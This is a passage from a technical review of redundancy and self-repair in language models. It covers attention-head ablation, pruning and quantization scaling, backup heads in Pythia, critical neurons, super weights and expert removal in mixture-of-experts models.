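Much of this looks like spare capacity, because the same heads tended to matter for different tasks. A reading task called ReCoRD and a common-sense task called Winogrande shared 76% of their top-scoring heads (the top 30% for each task), where chance would give 30%. On MathQA, a test not among the 14 tasks, a ranking averaged over all 14 worked almost as well as MathQA's own ranking. So a core of perhaps a third of the heads seems to account for most of the performance on tests like these.

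But Gong and colleagues proved that idle heads and dormant backups can both have a gradient of zero, so the scoring method can't distinguish them. A dormant backup in OPT-66B would get a low score and be among the first heads removed, so the 70% could include many backups. Conditional co-ablation, with the core heads removed first, would be a better test.

Removing the least important heads first is also the least damaging order. In the addition networks of Sager and colleagues, the network that could lose more units in this order tolerated random removal less well. Bansal and colleagues studied only one model size, so their 70% figure can't show a trend with size. They suggest that the model might be undertrained, in which case the unused heads would result from too little training rather than from size itself.

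### Removing half of the weights

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports the clearest trend with size. Frantar and Alistarh set half the weights in the linear layers of nine OPT models to zero, without retraining, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The table gives six of the nine models.

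| Parameters | Intact perplexity | Half removed by SparseGPT | Change | Smallest half removed, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 | 36.85 | +33% | 193 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 17.46 | +19% | 17,000 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 11.55 | +6% | 969 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.17 | +10% | 12,000 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 9.32 | −0.2% | 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 8.21 | −2% | 43,000 |

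The smallest model got much worse, while the two largest lost nothing. But simply deleting the smallest half of the weights (last column) ruined every model, and generally damaged the larger ones more.

The difference comes from what SparseGPT does after each deletion. It chooses weights that are easy to replace, and then adjusts the remaining weights so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs average 0, have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of ρ. Deleting w₁ causes an average squared error of w₁². If the algorithm also increases w₂ by ρw₁, the error falls to

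(1 − ρ²) · w₁²

With a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment removes 81% of the error. With uncorrelated inputs, it can't help.

SparseGPT therefore exploits repeated signals, like the repeated units that Casper and colleagues counted in image classifiers. Its success suggests that the inputs to each layer overlap more in larger OPT models, which is a kind of redundancy because the information is present more than once. But a network's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it can't use the overlap in the way that SparseGPT does. Ablating part of such a model may cause severe damage even though an algorithm could have repaired it. SparseGPT also removes weights from every component without necessarily removing any component entirely, so a model could be pruned successfully and still depend on particular heads.

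Frantar and Alistarh guess that larger models are easier to prune because they are more overparameterized. *COMPACT* (2025), which removes MLP units and rare vocabulary, also reports that removing units works better in larger models and describes this as typical of pruning methods.

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models by several methods. OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B kept competitive accuracy up to 30% or 40% pruning, while LLaMA-3.2-3B's accuracy fell sharply before 20%. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater redundancy of larger models. But OPT-30B and LLaMA-3.2-3B had the same average score before pruning, 0.62 out of 1. LLaMA-3.2-3B reached that score with a tenth of the parameters, so it should have less redundancy to lose. The amount each model had learned per parameter therefore explains the difference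 between these two at least as well as size does.

### Dividing the damage into parts

All of these experiments look at the final score, which can't show whether a component did little in the first place or whether others made up for its loss. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* separates the two. The researchers ablated retrieval heads, which fetch the right name in the indirect object task, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They then measured what every component contributed directly to the margin between the two names, before and after the ablation, using the intact model's normalization divisor both times. The change in the margin splits up as

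harm = D − R − B − N

Here D is the deficit, the direct contribution that the ablated heads no longer make. R is the suppression release, how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the right name. B is the backup response, the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs contribute. N is the part that comes from the change in normalization. Harm is the fall in the actual margin.

The formula is true by definition, since every change in the margin is counted in one of the four terms. It can't confirm or refute a theory of repair, but it does measure the size of each part. In GPT-2 XL, for example, ablating ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from the backup response and 0.32 from suppression release.

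Comparing models of different sizes requires doing similar damage to each. The top ten retrieval heads contribute about 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so ablating ten heads in every model would do unequal damage. The researchers instead used 1,000 prompts to find a set of heads in each model that together contribute a little over 0.8 logits. They sometimes weakened the last head in the set instead of zeroing it. They then tested the same ablations on 2,000 new prompts.

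In the 410-million-parameter model, the result was

0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067

The harm is negative, so the model favoured the right name slightly more after the ablation than before it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the result was

0.851 − 0.076 − 0.144 − 0.049 = 0.582

or 0.581 before the terms were rounded. This model repaired only about a third of the deficit. The table gives all six models, in logits.

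| Model | Deficit | Suppression release | Backup response | Normalization | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
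| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the ablation damage, and the three larger ones repaired less than half. Repair seems to drop abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than decline steadily, but six models are too few to be sure.

### What declined

The smallest and largest models differ mostly in how much reduced copy suppression contributed to the repair. In the 410M model, two thirds of the repair came from copy-suppression heads suppressing less, which isn't redundancy because those heads never supply the right name. Without this contribution, the two models are similar, with the backup response replacing 20% of the deficit at 410M and 17% at 12B. The 1B and 1.4B models are unusual because other components replaced the whole deficit almost on their own.

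*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* presents the backup response differently, counting only attention heads and expressing their response as a share of the damage that suppression release left unrepaired. This share fell from about 80% at 410M to 9% at 12B. The arithmetic is correct, but the 410M figure is high mainly because suppression release left only 0.214 logits to repair.

Larger models have less suppression for ablation to remove. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the final margin. In the 12B model they subtract 0.2 logits, or 5%. The researchers also measured the margin after each layer. In the four smaller models it rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and need suppression to correct this, while larger models form the answer more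 accurately to begin with.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but the overshoot depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, rather than with the wrong name alone, the average score in all six models was highest at the last layer.

### Holding the backups fixed

The backup response is a net figure, so helpful and harmful changes can cancel out. To measure the effect of the helpful changes, the researchers picked the heads responsible for 90% of the positive response in each model. They repeated the ablation while holding these heads at their intact outputs, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. In another run, they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed.

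| Model | Backup heads held | Harm, nothing held | Harm, backups held | Harm, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Holding the backups fixed increased the damage in every model, by 0.145 logits at 410M, 0.297 at 12B and a maximum of 0.840 at 2.8B. There is no sign that the effect was smaller in the large models, so they still have working backups. In the 12B model, the extra damage was four times the net change in the surviving attention heads' total contribution. Some of the backups' benefit must therefore either be offset by other heads in that total or reach the output through later components.

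Testing one compensating mechanism at a time can be misleading, as in the 1B model. Nearly all of its positive response came from a single backup head, yet holding that head fixed increased the damage by only 0.101 logits. Holding the suppression heads fixed as well increased it by another 0.940 logits. The suppression heads probably suppressed less when the backup head couldn't respond, so each mechanism compensated for the other.

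In the three largest models, the harm with both groups held fixed was greater than the original deficit. The rest of the network must therefore have responded in ways that, on balance, made the answer worse. The figures for the 1.4B model are less reliable, because its deficit shrank to 0.707 when the researchers held the backups fixed. The last head in the ablated set was only weakened, and it reacted to the change.

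### Four-bit weights, random pruning and OPT

The researchers then damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to four bits instead of removing them. They chose the number of heads so that the deficit was as close as possible to 0.5 logits. In Pythia, the harm was 55% of the deficit at 410 million parameters and 91% at 12 billion, though it did not rise steadily in between. In OPT, it was 41% at 125 million and 98% at 6.7 billion.

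These percentages measure the share of the damage that goes unrepaired, not the amount of damage. Rounding 170 retrieval heads in Pythia-2.8B didn't reach the 0.5-logit target. Suppose that rounding removes 0.6 logits of direct contribution from a small model and 0.2 from a large one. At the rates above, the small model's margin falls by 0.33 and the large model's by only 0.18, even though the large model repairs much less of its damage. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that rounding and pruning changed the weights less in deeper RoBERTa models. Larger models can therefore tolerate compression better overall and still be worse at compensating for the loss of a given contribution.

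Four OPT models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, also provided a check on the ablation results. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share that remained after suppression release grew with model size. In the largest model it slightly exceeded 100%, so the suppression heads were slightly increasing the deficit. This confirms the decline in release in a second model family, but it doesn't test the backup response again.

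Random pruning gave a weaker pattern. The researchers zeroed half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model at once. With random sets that included many of the top retrieval heads, repair declined with model size but stayed positive. With typical random sets, repair was near zero and showed no trend. Removing half of the heads also removes many of the backups, so this is a harsher test than ablating the retrieval heads alone.

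All these results come from one task, with prompts built from 30 templates, and from a single training run at each size. Induction heads didn't seem to be repaired even in the smaller models that Rushing and Nanda studied, so the trend could easily differ for other abilities.

### Less repair without more concentrated causes

Removing some components does more damage in larger models, but the head counts don't support the conclusion that these models depend on fewer components. The table compares the number of heads the researchers classed as retrieval heads with the total number in each Pythia design.

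| Model | All attention heads | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads | Selected backup heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 98 | 26% | 9 |
| 1B | 128 | 27 | 21% | 1 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% | 14 |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 19 |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 32 |
| 12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 34 |

The number of retrieval heads quadrupled between the smallest and largest models, but their share of all heads stayed close to a quarter. The number of backup heads also grew with the total, making up 1% to 4% of it. The 1B model has only 128 heads, fewer than the 410M model, which probably explains its low counts. Retrieval is therefore spread over more heads in the larger models, mostly because those models have more heads in total.

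A head was counted as a retrieval head if it often attended to the relevant names, whether or not it contributed much to the answer. The count therefore would not show whether, for example, ten of the 389 heads in the 12B model supplied most of the margin. A count weighted by contribution, like the effective number of units that Sager and colleagues used, would be more informative.

Repair and spread can change independently. The five voters in the example near the start repair nothing, yet the answer stays the same if any three are removed. The 12B model is partly similar, because its answer would usually stay the same even though two thirds of the deficit reached the output. Its intact margin averages about 4.3 logits, so a loss of 0.58 leaves about 3.7. If the two names were the only options, the probability of the right one would fall from 98.7% to 97.7%.

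When the rest of the network repairs less of the damage from an ablation, the fall in the margin is closer to what the ablated heads were contributing. On this task, ablation therefore measures individual contributions more accurately in Pythia-12B than in Pythia-410M, where a set of useful retrieval heads would appear slightly harmful.

### Tokens per parameter

The Pythia models were all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, in the same order. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* treats this as a control for training, and it does rule out differences in the data. But the number of tokens per parameter is then inversely proportional to model size. It falls nearly thirtyfold, from about 730 at 410M parameters to 300 at 1B, 107 at 2.8B and 25 at 12B.

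The drop in repair could therefore have occurred because size reduces repair or because long training increases it, perhaps by strengthening the copy-suppression heads. The pattern is evidence against the explanation that repair depends on spare capacity and long training uses up that capacity. If that were true, the 410M model should have repaired the least, but it repaired more than the whole deficit.

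Pythia's saved checkpoints could help separate the two causes. After 5,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 410M model had seen about 10 billion tokens, or 26 per parameter, nearly the same ratio as the finished 12B model. If the early 410M model repaired as little as the finished 12B model, training length would be the better explanation, though an early checkpoint may be too poor at the task for a fair comparison. The researchers examined that checkpoint, along with others from four of the models, but only without ablation. They found that suppression and the overshoot tended to develop together during training, sometimes rising and then levelling off or declining.

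### Does longer training use up spare capacity?

There is more evidence on training length from quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded their weights. The damage grew with the amount of training text and shrank with model size. In the smallest models at low precision, the damage grew so fast that more training made the rounded model worse overall. At a fixed precision, their fitted formula is

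extra loss ∝ D^0.51 / N^0.34

where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar relation in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, mostly from Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its exponents were 0.53 for tokens and 0.23 for parameters. Three-bit weights did almost no damage to the 12B model until it had been trained on about 100 billion tokens, but they damaged the smaller models earlier and more severely.

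The two formulas allow a rough test of the question raised at the start, whether a larger model is still more robust when the training text grows with it. The table shows the damage they predict.

| Change | *Scaling Laws for Precision* | *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the tokens, same size | 3.2 times the damage | 3.4 times |
| 10 times the parameters, same tokens | 0.45 times | 0.59 times |
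| 10 times both | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |

With tokens per parameter held constant, the larger model is slightly more fragile. If size by itself produced robustness, the last row would be below 1. Kumar and colleagues consider their two exponents close enough to treat the damage as depending roughly on tokens per parameter alone, which would put the last row near 1. Either result favours the overparameterization hypothesis over the one based on size. But the exponents vary with the training set-up, and extrapolating them to models a thousand times larger would be risky.

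Both papers suggest explanations based on how fully a model uses its weights. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more information. They also speculate that features learned late in training build on earlier ones, so one error would spread further. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* points out that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones. A model that is still changing quickly has to work across a range of weight values, so rounding should disturb it less.

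Li and colleagues had found the opposite in 2020. Their larger RoBERTa models had trained for fewer steps, so they fine-tuned models from different stages of pretraining and rounded their weights to four bits. Accuracy fell by about the same amount regardless of pretraining length, but the loss depended heavily on model size.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, may explain the conflict. They argue that the earlier studies confused the effect of the amount of text with that of the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained at a constant learning rate on about 10 trillion tokens, or over 3,000 per parameter. During that time, the damage from four-bit rounding rose at first and then stayed fairly level. It rose sharply only when the developers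 began to lower the learning rate.

The same team then trained a 160-million-parameter model in separate runs, lowering the learning rate at different points from 12 to 100 billion tokens. The damage was similar after each run, although the longest used about eight times as much text as the shortest. In a 70-million-parameter model the damage grew with more text, but more slowly than under the schedule used by Kumar and colleagues, who had also tried a different schedule on their smallest model and found that the damage still grew. So text per parameter probably matters in very small models trained for a long time, while the learning rate matters more in ordinary ones. The RoBERTa result fits this explanation, since Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint before rounding it, which may have evened out the differences in learning rate.

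This weakens the case that long training uses up spare capacity, because lowering the learning rate needn't fill idle components. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues connect the effect to the shape of the loss around the final weights. A high learning rate keeps a model in regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and a low one lets it settle into narrower regions where they affect it more. Averaging weights can make a model more tolerant of rounding again. The released version of SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two sets of weights from different stages of training, and three-bit rounding damaged it less than it damaged either set alone. Averaging adds no components, so a model's tolerance of rounding can change considerably while the number of potential backups stays the same.

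## Small groups of critical neurons in large language models

Large language models can lose many attention heads or weights with little damage on average, but some of their behaviours depend on a handful of neurons. Redundancy can still exist within such a small group, or between several small groups that could each produce the same output, even though it seems to require many components doing the same job.

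### Finding groups without choosing a task

Most studies of language model components start with a task, such as naming the indirect object, and then look for the components that perform it. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in ordinary text without choosing a task first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical writing. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by the size of

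activation × gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction

which estimates how much the prediction depends on that neuron. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

They then linked two neurons if both appeared on these shortlists for the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm divided the linked neurons into groups, which they call communities, and they kept those with up to 128 neurons. They treated 17 neurons separately as "always on" because these appeared on the shortlist for over 20% of prompts.

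To test the communities, they zeroed neurons on another ten million prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, which is 0 if nothing changes. If the model gave a token a probability of 1 and zeroing the neurons lowers that probability to q, the divergence is −ln q, so 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 82% and 0.7 to 50%. A community explains a prompt within a chosen set of layers if it passes three tests.

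| Test | MLP neurons zeroed in the chosen layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Without the layer necessity test, any community would pass the sufficiency test in layers that have no effect on the prompt.

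### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community has six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial".

On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, equivalent to a token's probability falling from 100% to below 1%. Zeroing all 86,016 MLP neurons in these layers except those six and four always-on neurons gave a median of only 0.053.

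Zeroing all but the four always-on neurons gave 3.15, which is less damage than zeroing the six alone. Perhaps some of the other neurons make words that don't fit "an" more likely, and do more harm without the six to outweigh them.

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts for which the community had passed the tests. Throughout, they zeroed the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except the always-on ones. The last column converts each divergence into the probability left for a token that originally had a probability of 1.

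| Neurons removed from the six | Mean divergence | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 94% |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 | 93% to 94% |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 52% |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 11% |
| All six | 4.56 | 1% |

The last row differs from the earlier figure of 4.99 because that figure was a median over other prompts, with the rest of the neurons in those layers still working.

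The layer-14 neuron is the strongest. Keeping only that neuron gives a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 for keeping none. Yet removing only that neuron from the group changes almost nothing. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it, since keeping just those two gives a divergence of about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome, several combinations of them are enough, and no single one is needed.

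The results fit both voting and backup. In the earlier example, the five voters don't compensate for each other, yet each removal increases the divergence by more than the last (0.02, 0.11, 0.36, 0.83 and 1.53 after one to five removals). Backup neurons could produce a similar curve. The six neurons are all in different layers, so the later ones could respond to the loss of the earlier ones. Measuring each neuron's contribution to the logits after every removal would help distinguish voting from backup.

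Some small groups of neurons are not redundant. One community of neurons copies names and terms from earlier in the prompt, and removing one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What 10.3% coverage leaves unexplained

Communities explained 10.3% of the held-out prompts. As a control, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. In a smaller run, the shuffled communities explained about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real ones, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons the method groups together.

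A prompt counts as explained if a community accounts for what the MLP neurons in at least one layer contribute at the last token, while every attention head and all other layers keep working. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that did this for at least 12 layers at once.

The explained behaviours are also mostly simple. A language model sorted the communities by function, assigning 42% of them to common phrases such as "each other" and less than 4% to retrieval and computation, including arithmetic. These labels are approximate, but they suggest that the method finds local word choices more easily than reasoning.

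Small groups of neurons, rather than diffuse causes, may explain some of the other 89.7% of outputs. The method could have missed these groups because the prompts contained too few examples of a behaviour, or because it assigned a shared neuron to the wrong group. It also can't find groups that work across several token positions.

The necessity test also excludes some redundancy, so prompts with highly redundant causes are among those this method is least able to explain. If two separate groups of neurons could each produce the right word, both would fail the test and the prompt would count as unexplained. Something similar happens with "to give you an", where removing the six neurons hardly affects the prediction "example", probably because the phrase itself is enough to predict it.

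### Critical neurons that fail together

The neurons behind "an" affect one kind of prediction. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose loss would destroy a model's language ability. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, and so on, until perplexity on a short passage rose at least tenfold.

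Masking between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely impair each of 21 large language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, masking seven neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.4 to 3,900,000 and reduced scores on seven tests to zero. The number of neurons needed didn't consistently increase with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 3 in the smallest model, 45 in the 32-billion-parameter model and 3 in the largest.

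In two small models, the researchers masked every combination of the four critical neurons. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons masked.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| 2 | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| 3 | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| 4 | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

The table shows that any one of the four neurons is enough to prevent collapse. This is nearly the opposite of what Qin and colleagues describe, which is a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others. If each neuron needed the other three, masking any one would break the circuit.

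Joint ablation supports this reading. In the 1B model, masking each of the four neurons alone raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by amounts that sum to 0.09, while masking all four together raises it by 11.4, about 125 times as much. Masking neurons only in pairs would have revealed almost none of this redundancy.

The evidence for the other 19 models is weaker because the search masks neurons in a fixed order. If a model collapses after the third neuron is masked, the first two may have been backing it up, or the third may have been critical on its own. Masking the third neuron alone would distinguish these two cases.

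### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found a single critical parameter. Removing one weight from Llama-7B lowered its average accuracy on a set of tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

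They call such a parameter a super weight. In Llama-7B it is in the down projection of an early layer. The down projection is the last step of an MLP and converts the units' activations into the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The super weight multiplies an already large activation, producing a huge number, called the super activation, in one position of the stream. The shortcut connections then carry this number through the remaining layers, with the same size and position regardless of the prompt.

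Without the super weight, the model puts much more probability on words like "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the weight gave its highest probability, 9.0%, to "the". When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the super activation, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight also affects the model in some other way.

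Most of the models examined for super weights had no more than three, and the maximum was six. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models. All five collapsed, including Mistral-7B, where they zeroed only one weight.

They also zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models. This had no measurable effect, and they concluded that super weights aren't universal. But Yu and colleagues find super weights by spikes in activation, not by size, so this test may have removed the wrong weights. Two of the five models were the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, which belong to the family where any one of four critical neurons was enough, so another possible explanation is that the removed weights had a backup.

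Critical neurons and super weights may be closely related. Most of the critical neurons were also in down projections. There, a "neuron" appears to mean one of the numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream, and a super activation is one such number. Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons aren't merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not outliers in scale, since an unusually large activation would also behave the same way at every precision.

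Another of their experiments suggests that the size of the activations does matter. In Llama-3.3-70B, setting the seven critical activations to zero raised perplexity to 3.9 million, but reversing their signs, which leaves their size unchanged, raised it only to 26. A large activation could therefore still have much of its usual effect on normalization after its sign is reversed.

If the two findings concern the same mechanism, its redundancy varies between models. Llama-7B has a single point of failure, while Llama-3.2-1B has four neurons, any one of which can prevent collapse. Neither finding does much to explain why a model gave a particular answer, such as naming Paris rather than Lyon as the capital of France, because the model needs the same few components for every prompt.

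### Signed and absolute contributions

To find the causes of a particular answer, a researcher can add up what every component contributes to the answer's logit. Researchers commonly report the smallest number of components that account for 90% of the total, but the total can be defined in several ways. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows that the number of components in the explanation depends heavily on how the researcher treats negative contributions.

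Suppose three components add 5, 3 and 2 to the right token's logit. Another 50 components add 0.4 each, and 50 more subtract 0.4 each. The small contributions cancel, so the total is 10.

| Denominator | Total | 90% of the total | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net contribution | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Positive contributions only | 30 | 27 | 46 |
| Absolute contributions | 50 | 45 | 91 |

Real models show the same effect on a larger scale. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small design. It has 46,080 components, counting each MLP unit and each channel of an attention head (one of the 64 numbers a head produces). Across 115 fairly confident predictions, the median count was 53 with the net denominator, 11,974 with positive contributions only, and 23,971 with absolute contributions.

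Oskin prefers the net count because most of the cancelling contributions seem to maintain the residual stream rather than count for or against an answer. A linear map that was the same for every prompt could predict 74% of what a typical layer adds to the stream. Replacing one layer's output with the map's prediction left the predicted token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases.

This is a good reason not to treat all 23,971 components as causes of the answer. But contributions that cancel can still matter. In the example, removing all 100 small components leaves the logit at 10, while removing only the 50 positive ones lowers it to −10. The net count also identifies only one of the groups that could reach the target. Any 23 of the small positive components add up to 9.2, which exceeds the target of 9 without any of the three large ones.

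### Why a small sufficient set can't rule out redundancy

Oskin also tested the components by ablation. Removing them in order of contribution changed the model's prediction after a median of 13. A separate search for sufficient sets found that a median of eight components could produce the right token when every other component at that position was zeroed. Eight random components never did this. Other positions in the text kept working normally, so the eight could still use information that the model had processed there.

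In twelve models trained by other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the sufficient sets had 2 to 16 components, and the largest models had sets near the low end of that range. Tracing everything a prediction draws on back through the layers gave 1% to 3% of the model's components, and this share didn't grow with model size. The number of components can still grow, because 2% of 46,080 components is about 920, and 2% of ten times as many is about 9,200.

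The example of the five voters shows why we can't infer that only a few components cause each prediction and that there is little redundancy. Each voter adds 1 logit to the right name, and the margin that the name would have without them varies across the table.

| Margin without the voters | Smallest sufficient set | Number of such sets | Removals needed to change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
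| −2.5 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| −1.5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The answer requires all five voters in the top row, which has no redundancy, but any one of them is enough in the bottom row. The smallest sufficient set therefore shrinks as redundancy increases, so a highly redundant model would have a small one. A model in which only two components do anything useful could also have a small one, so the size of the set alone doesn't show whether a model is redundant.

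Oskin's results indicate that many predictions have alternative sets of components that can produce them. The search found a sufficient set for 89% of predictions when it began from the strongest contributors and for 85% when it began from random components. The two sets usually overlapped, but about a fifth of the pairs had no components in common. Oskin calls such predictions overdetermined, because the model contains at least two separate groups that could each produce the answer.

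The intact model also compensated for removals. The logit of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of what the removed components had contributed. Some of this compensation may be an arithmetic effect of normalization, since the measurement used the token's logit and not its margin.

A group that is both sufficient and necessary, like the six neurons behind "an", is stronger evidence that neurons outside the group cannot replace it, because removing the whole group changes the output. Neurons within the group can still replace each other. Researchers could count a prediction's alternative sets by finding one sufficient set, removing it from the intact model, and repeating the search until no remaining set recovers the original answer. If the search took more rounds in larger models, redundancy would be growing with scale even though each sufficient set stayed small.

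## Expert removal in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open language models split each MLP into separate experts and use only a few of them for each token. Engineers can often delete half of the experts from such a model and keep most of its test performance. But in one model, deleting three particular experts out of 6,144 makes its output repetitive.

### How the router chooses

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small calculation called the router gives every expert a probability. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

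layer output = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

where x is the layer's input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. In some models gᵢ is simply the router's probability. Others rescale the k probabilities so that they add up to 1. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token.

With this design, a model can hold many more parameters than it uses at once. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, running 8 of the 384 experts in each layer plus a shared one. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) note that such models train more efficiently and respond faster than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. But every expert takes up memory, so engineers look for experts to delete.

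Removing an expert can mean hiding it from the router or zeroing its output. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that assigns four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the layer runs the top two, their rescaled weights are 0.57 and 0.43. Hiding the first expert from the router brings in the third, and the weights become 0.60 for the second and 0.40 for the third. Zeroing the first expert's output instead leaves only the second, still at 0.43. Hiding an expert therefore tests whether the next-ranked expert is an adequate substitute, while zeroing its output tests whether a substitute is needed at all.

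### Specialists or copies

If experts specialize, removing one may delete knowledge that no other expert holds. But *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that tokens sent to different experts often require the same common knowledge, so several experts may each learn it. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) tested a model with a shared expert and many small routed ones. Disabling the top routed experts raised the loss more in this model than in one with an older design, GShard, which suggests that its routed experts were less redundant.

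Developers penalize uneven use of experts. The usual penalty is n · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and one chosen per token, the penalty is 1 if each gets a quarter of the tokens and 4 if one is certain to get them all. Developers often calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts (Wang, Bhagia and Min, *EMO*, 2026). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B as an exception because its developers balanced expert use over much larger batches.

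*EMO* compared two models with 14 billion parameters, trained on the same trillion tokens. One was standard, and the other required all the tokens in a document to share a limited pool of experts. The full models performed similarly, though the second was slightly behind on four of five sets of tests. When only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each exam subject were kept, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and the second about 1. With an eighth of the experts, they lost about 15 and 3 points. The second model probably tolerated these removals because it used fewer experts for each subject, rather than because it had more redundant copies.

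### Seven of eight experts

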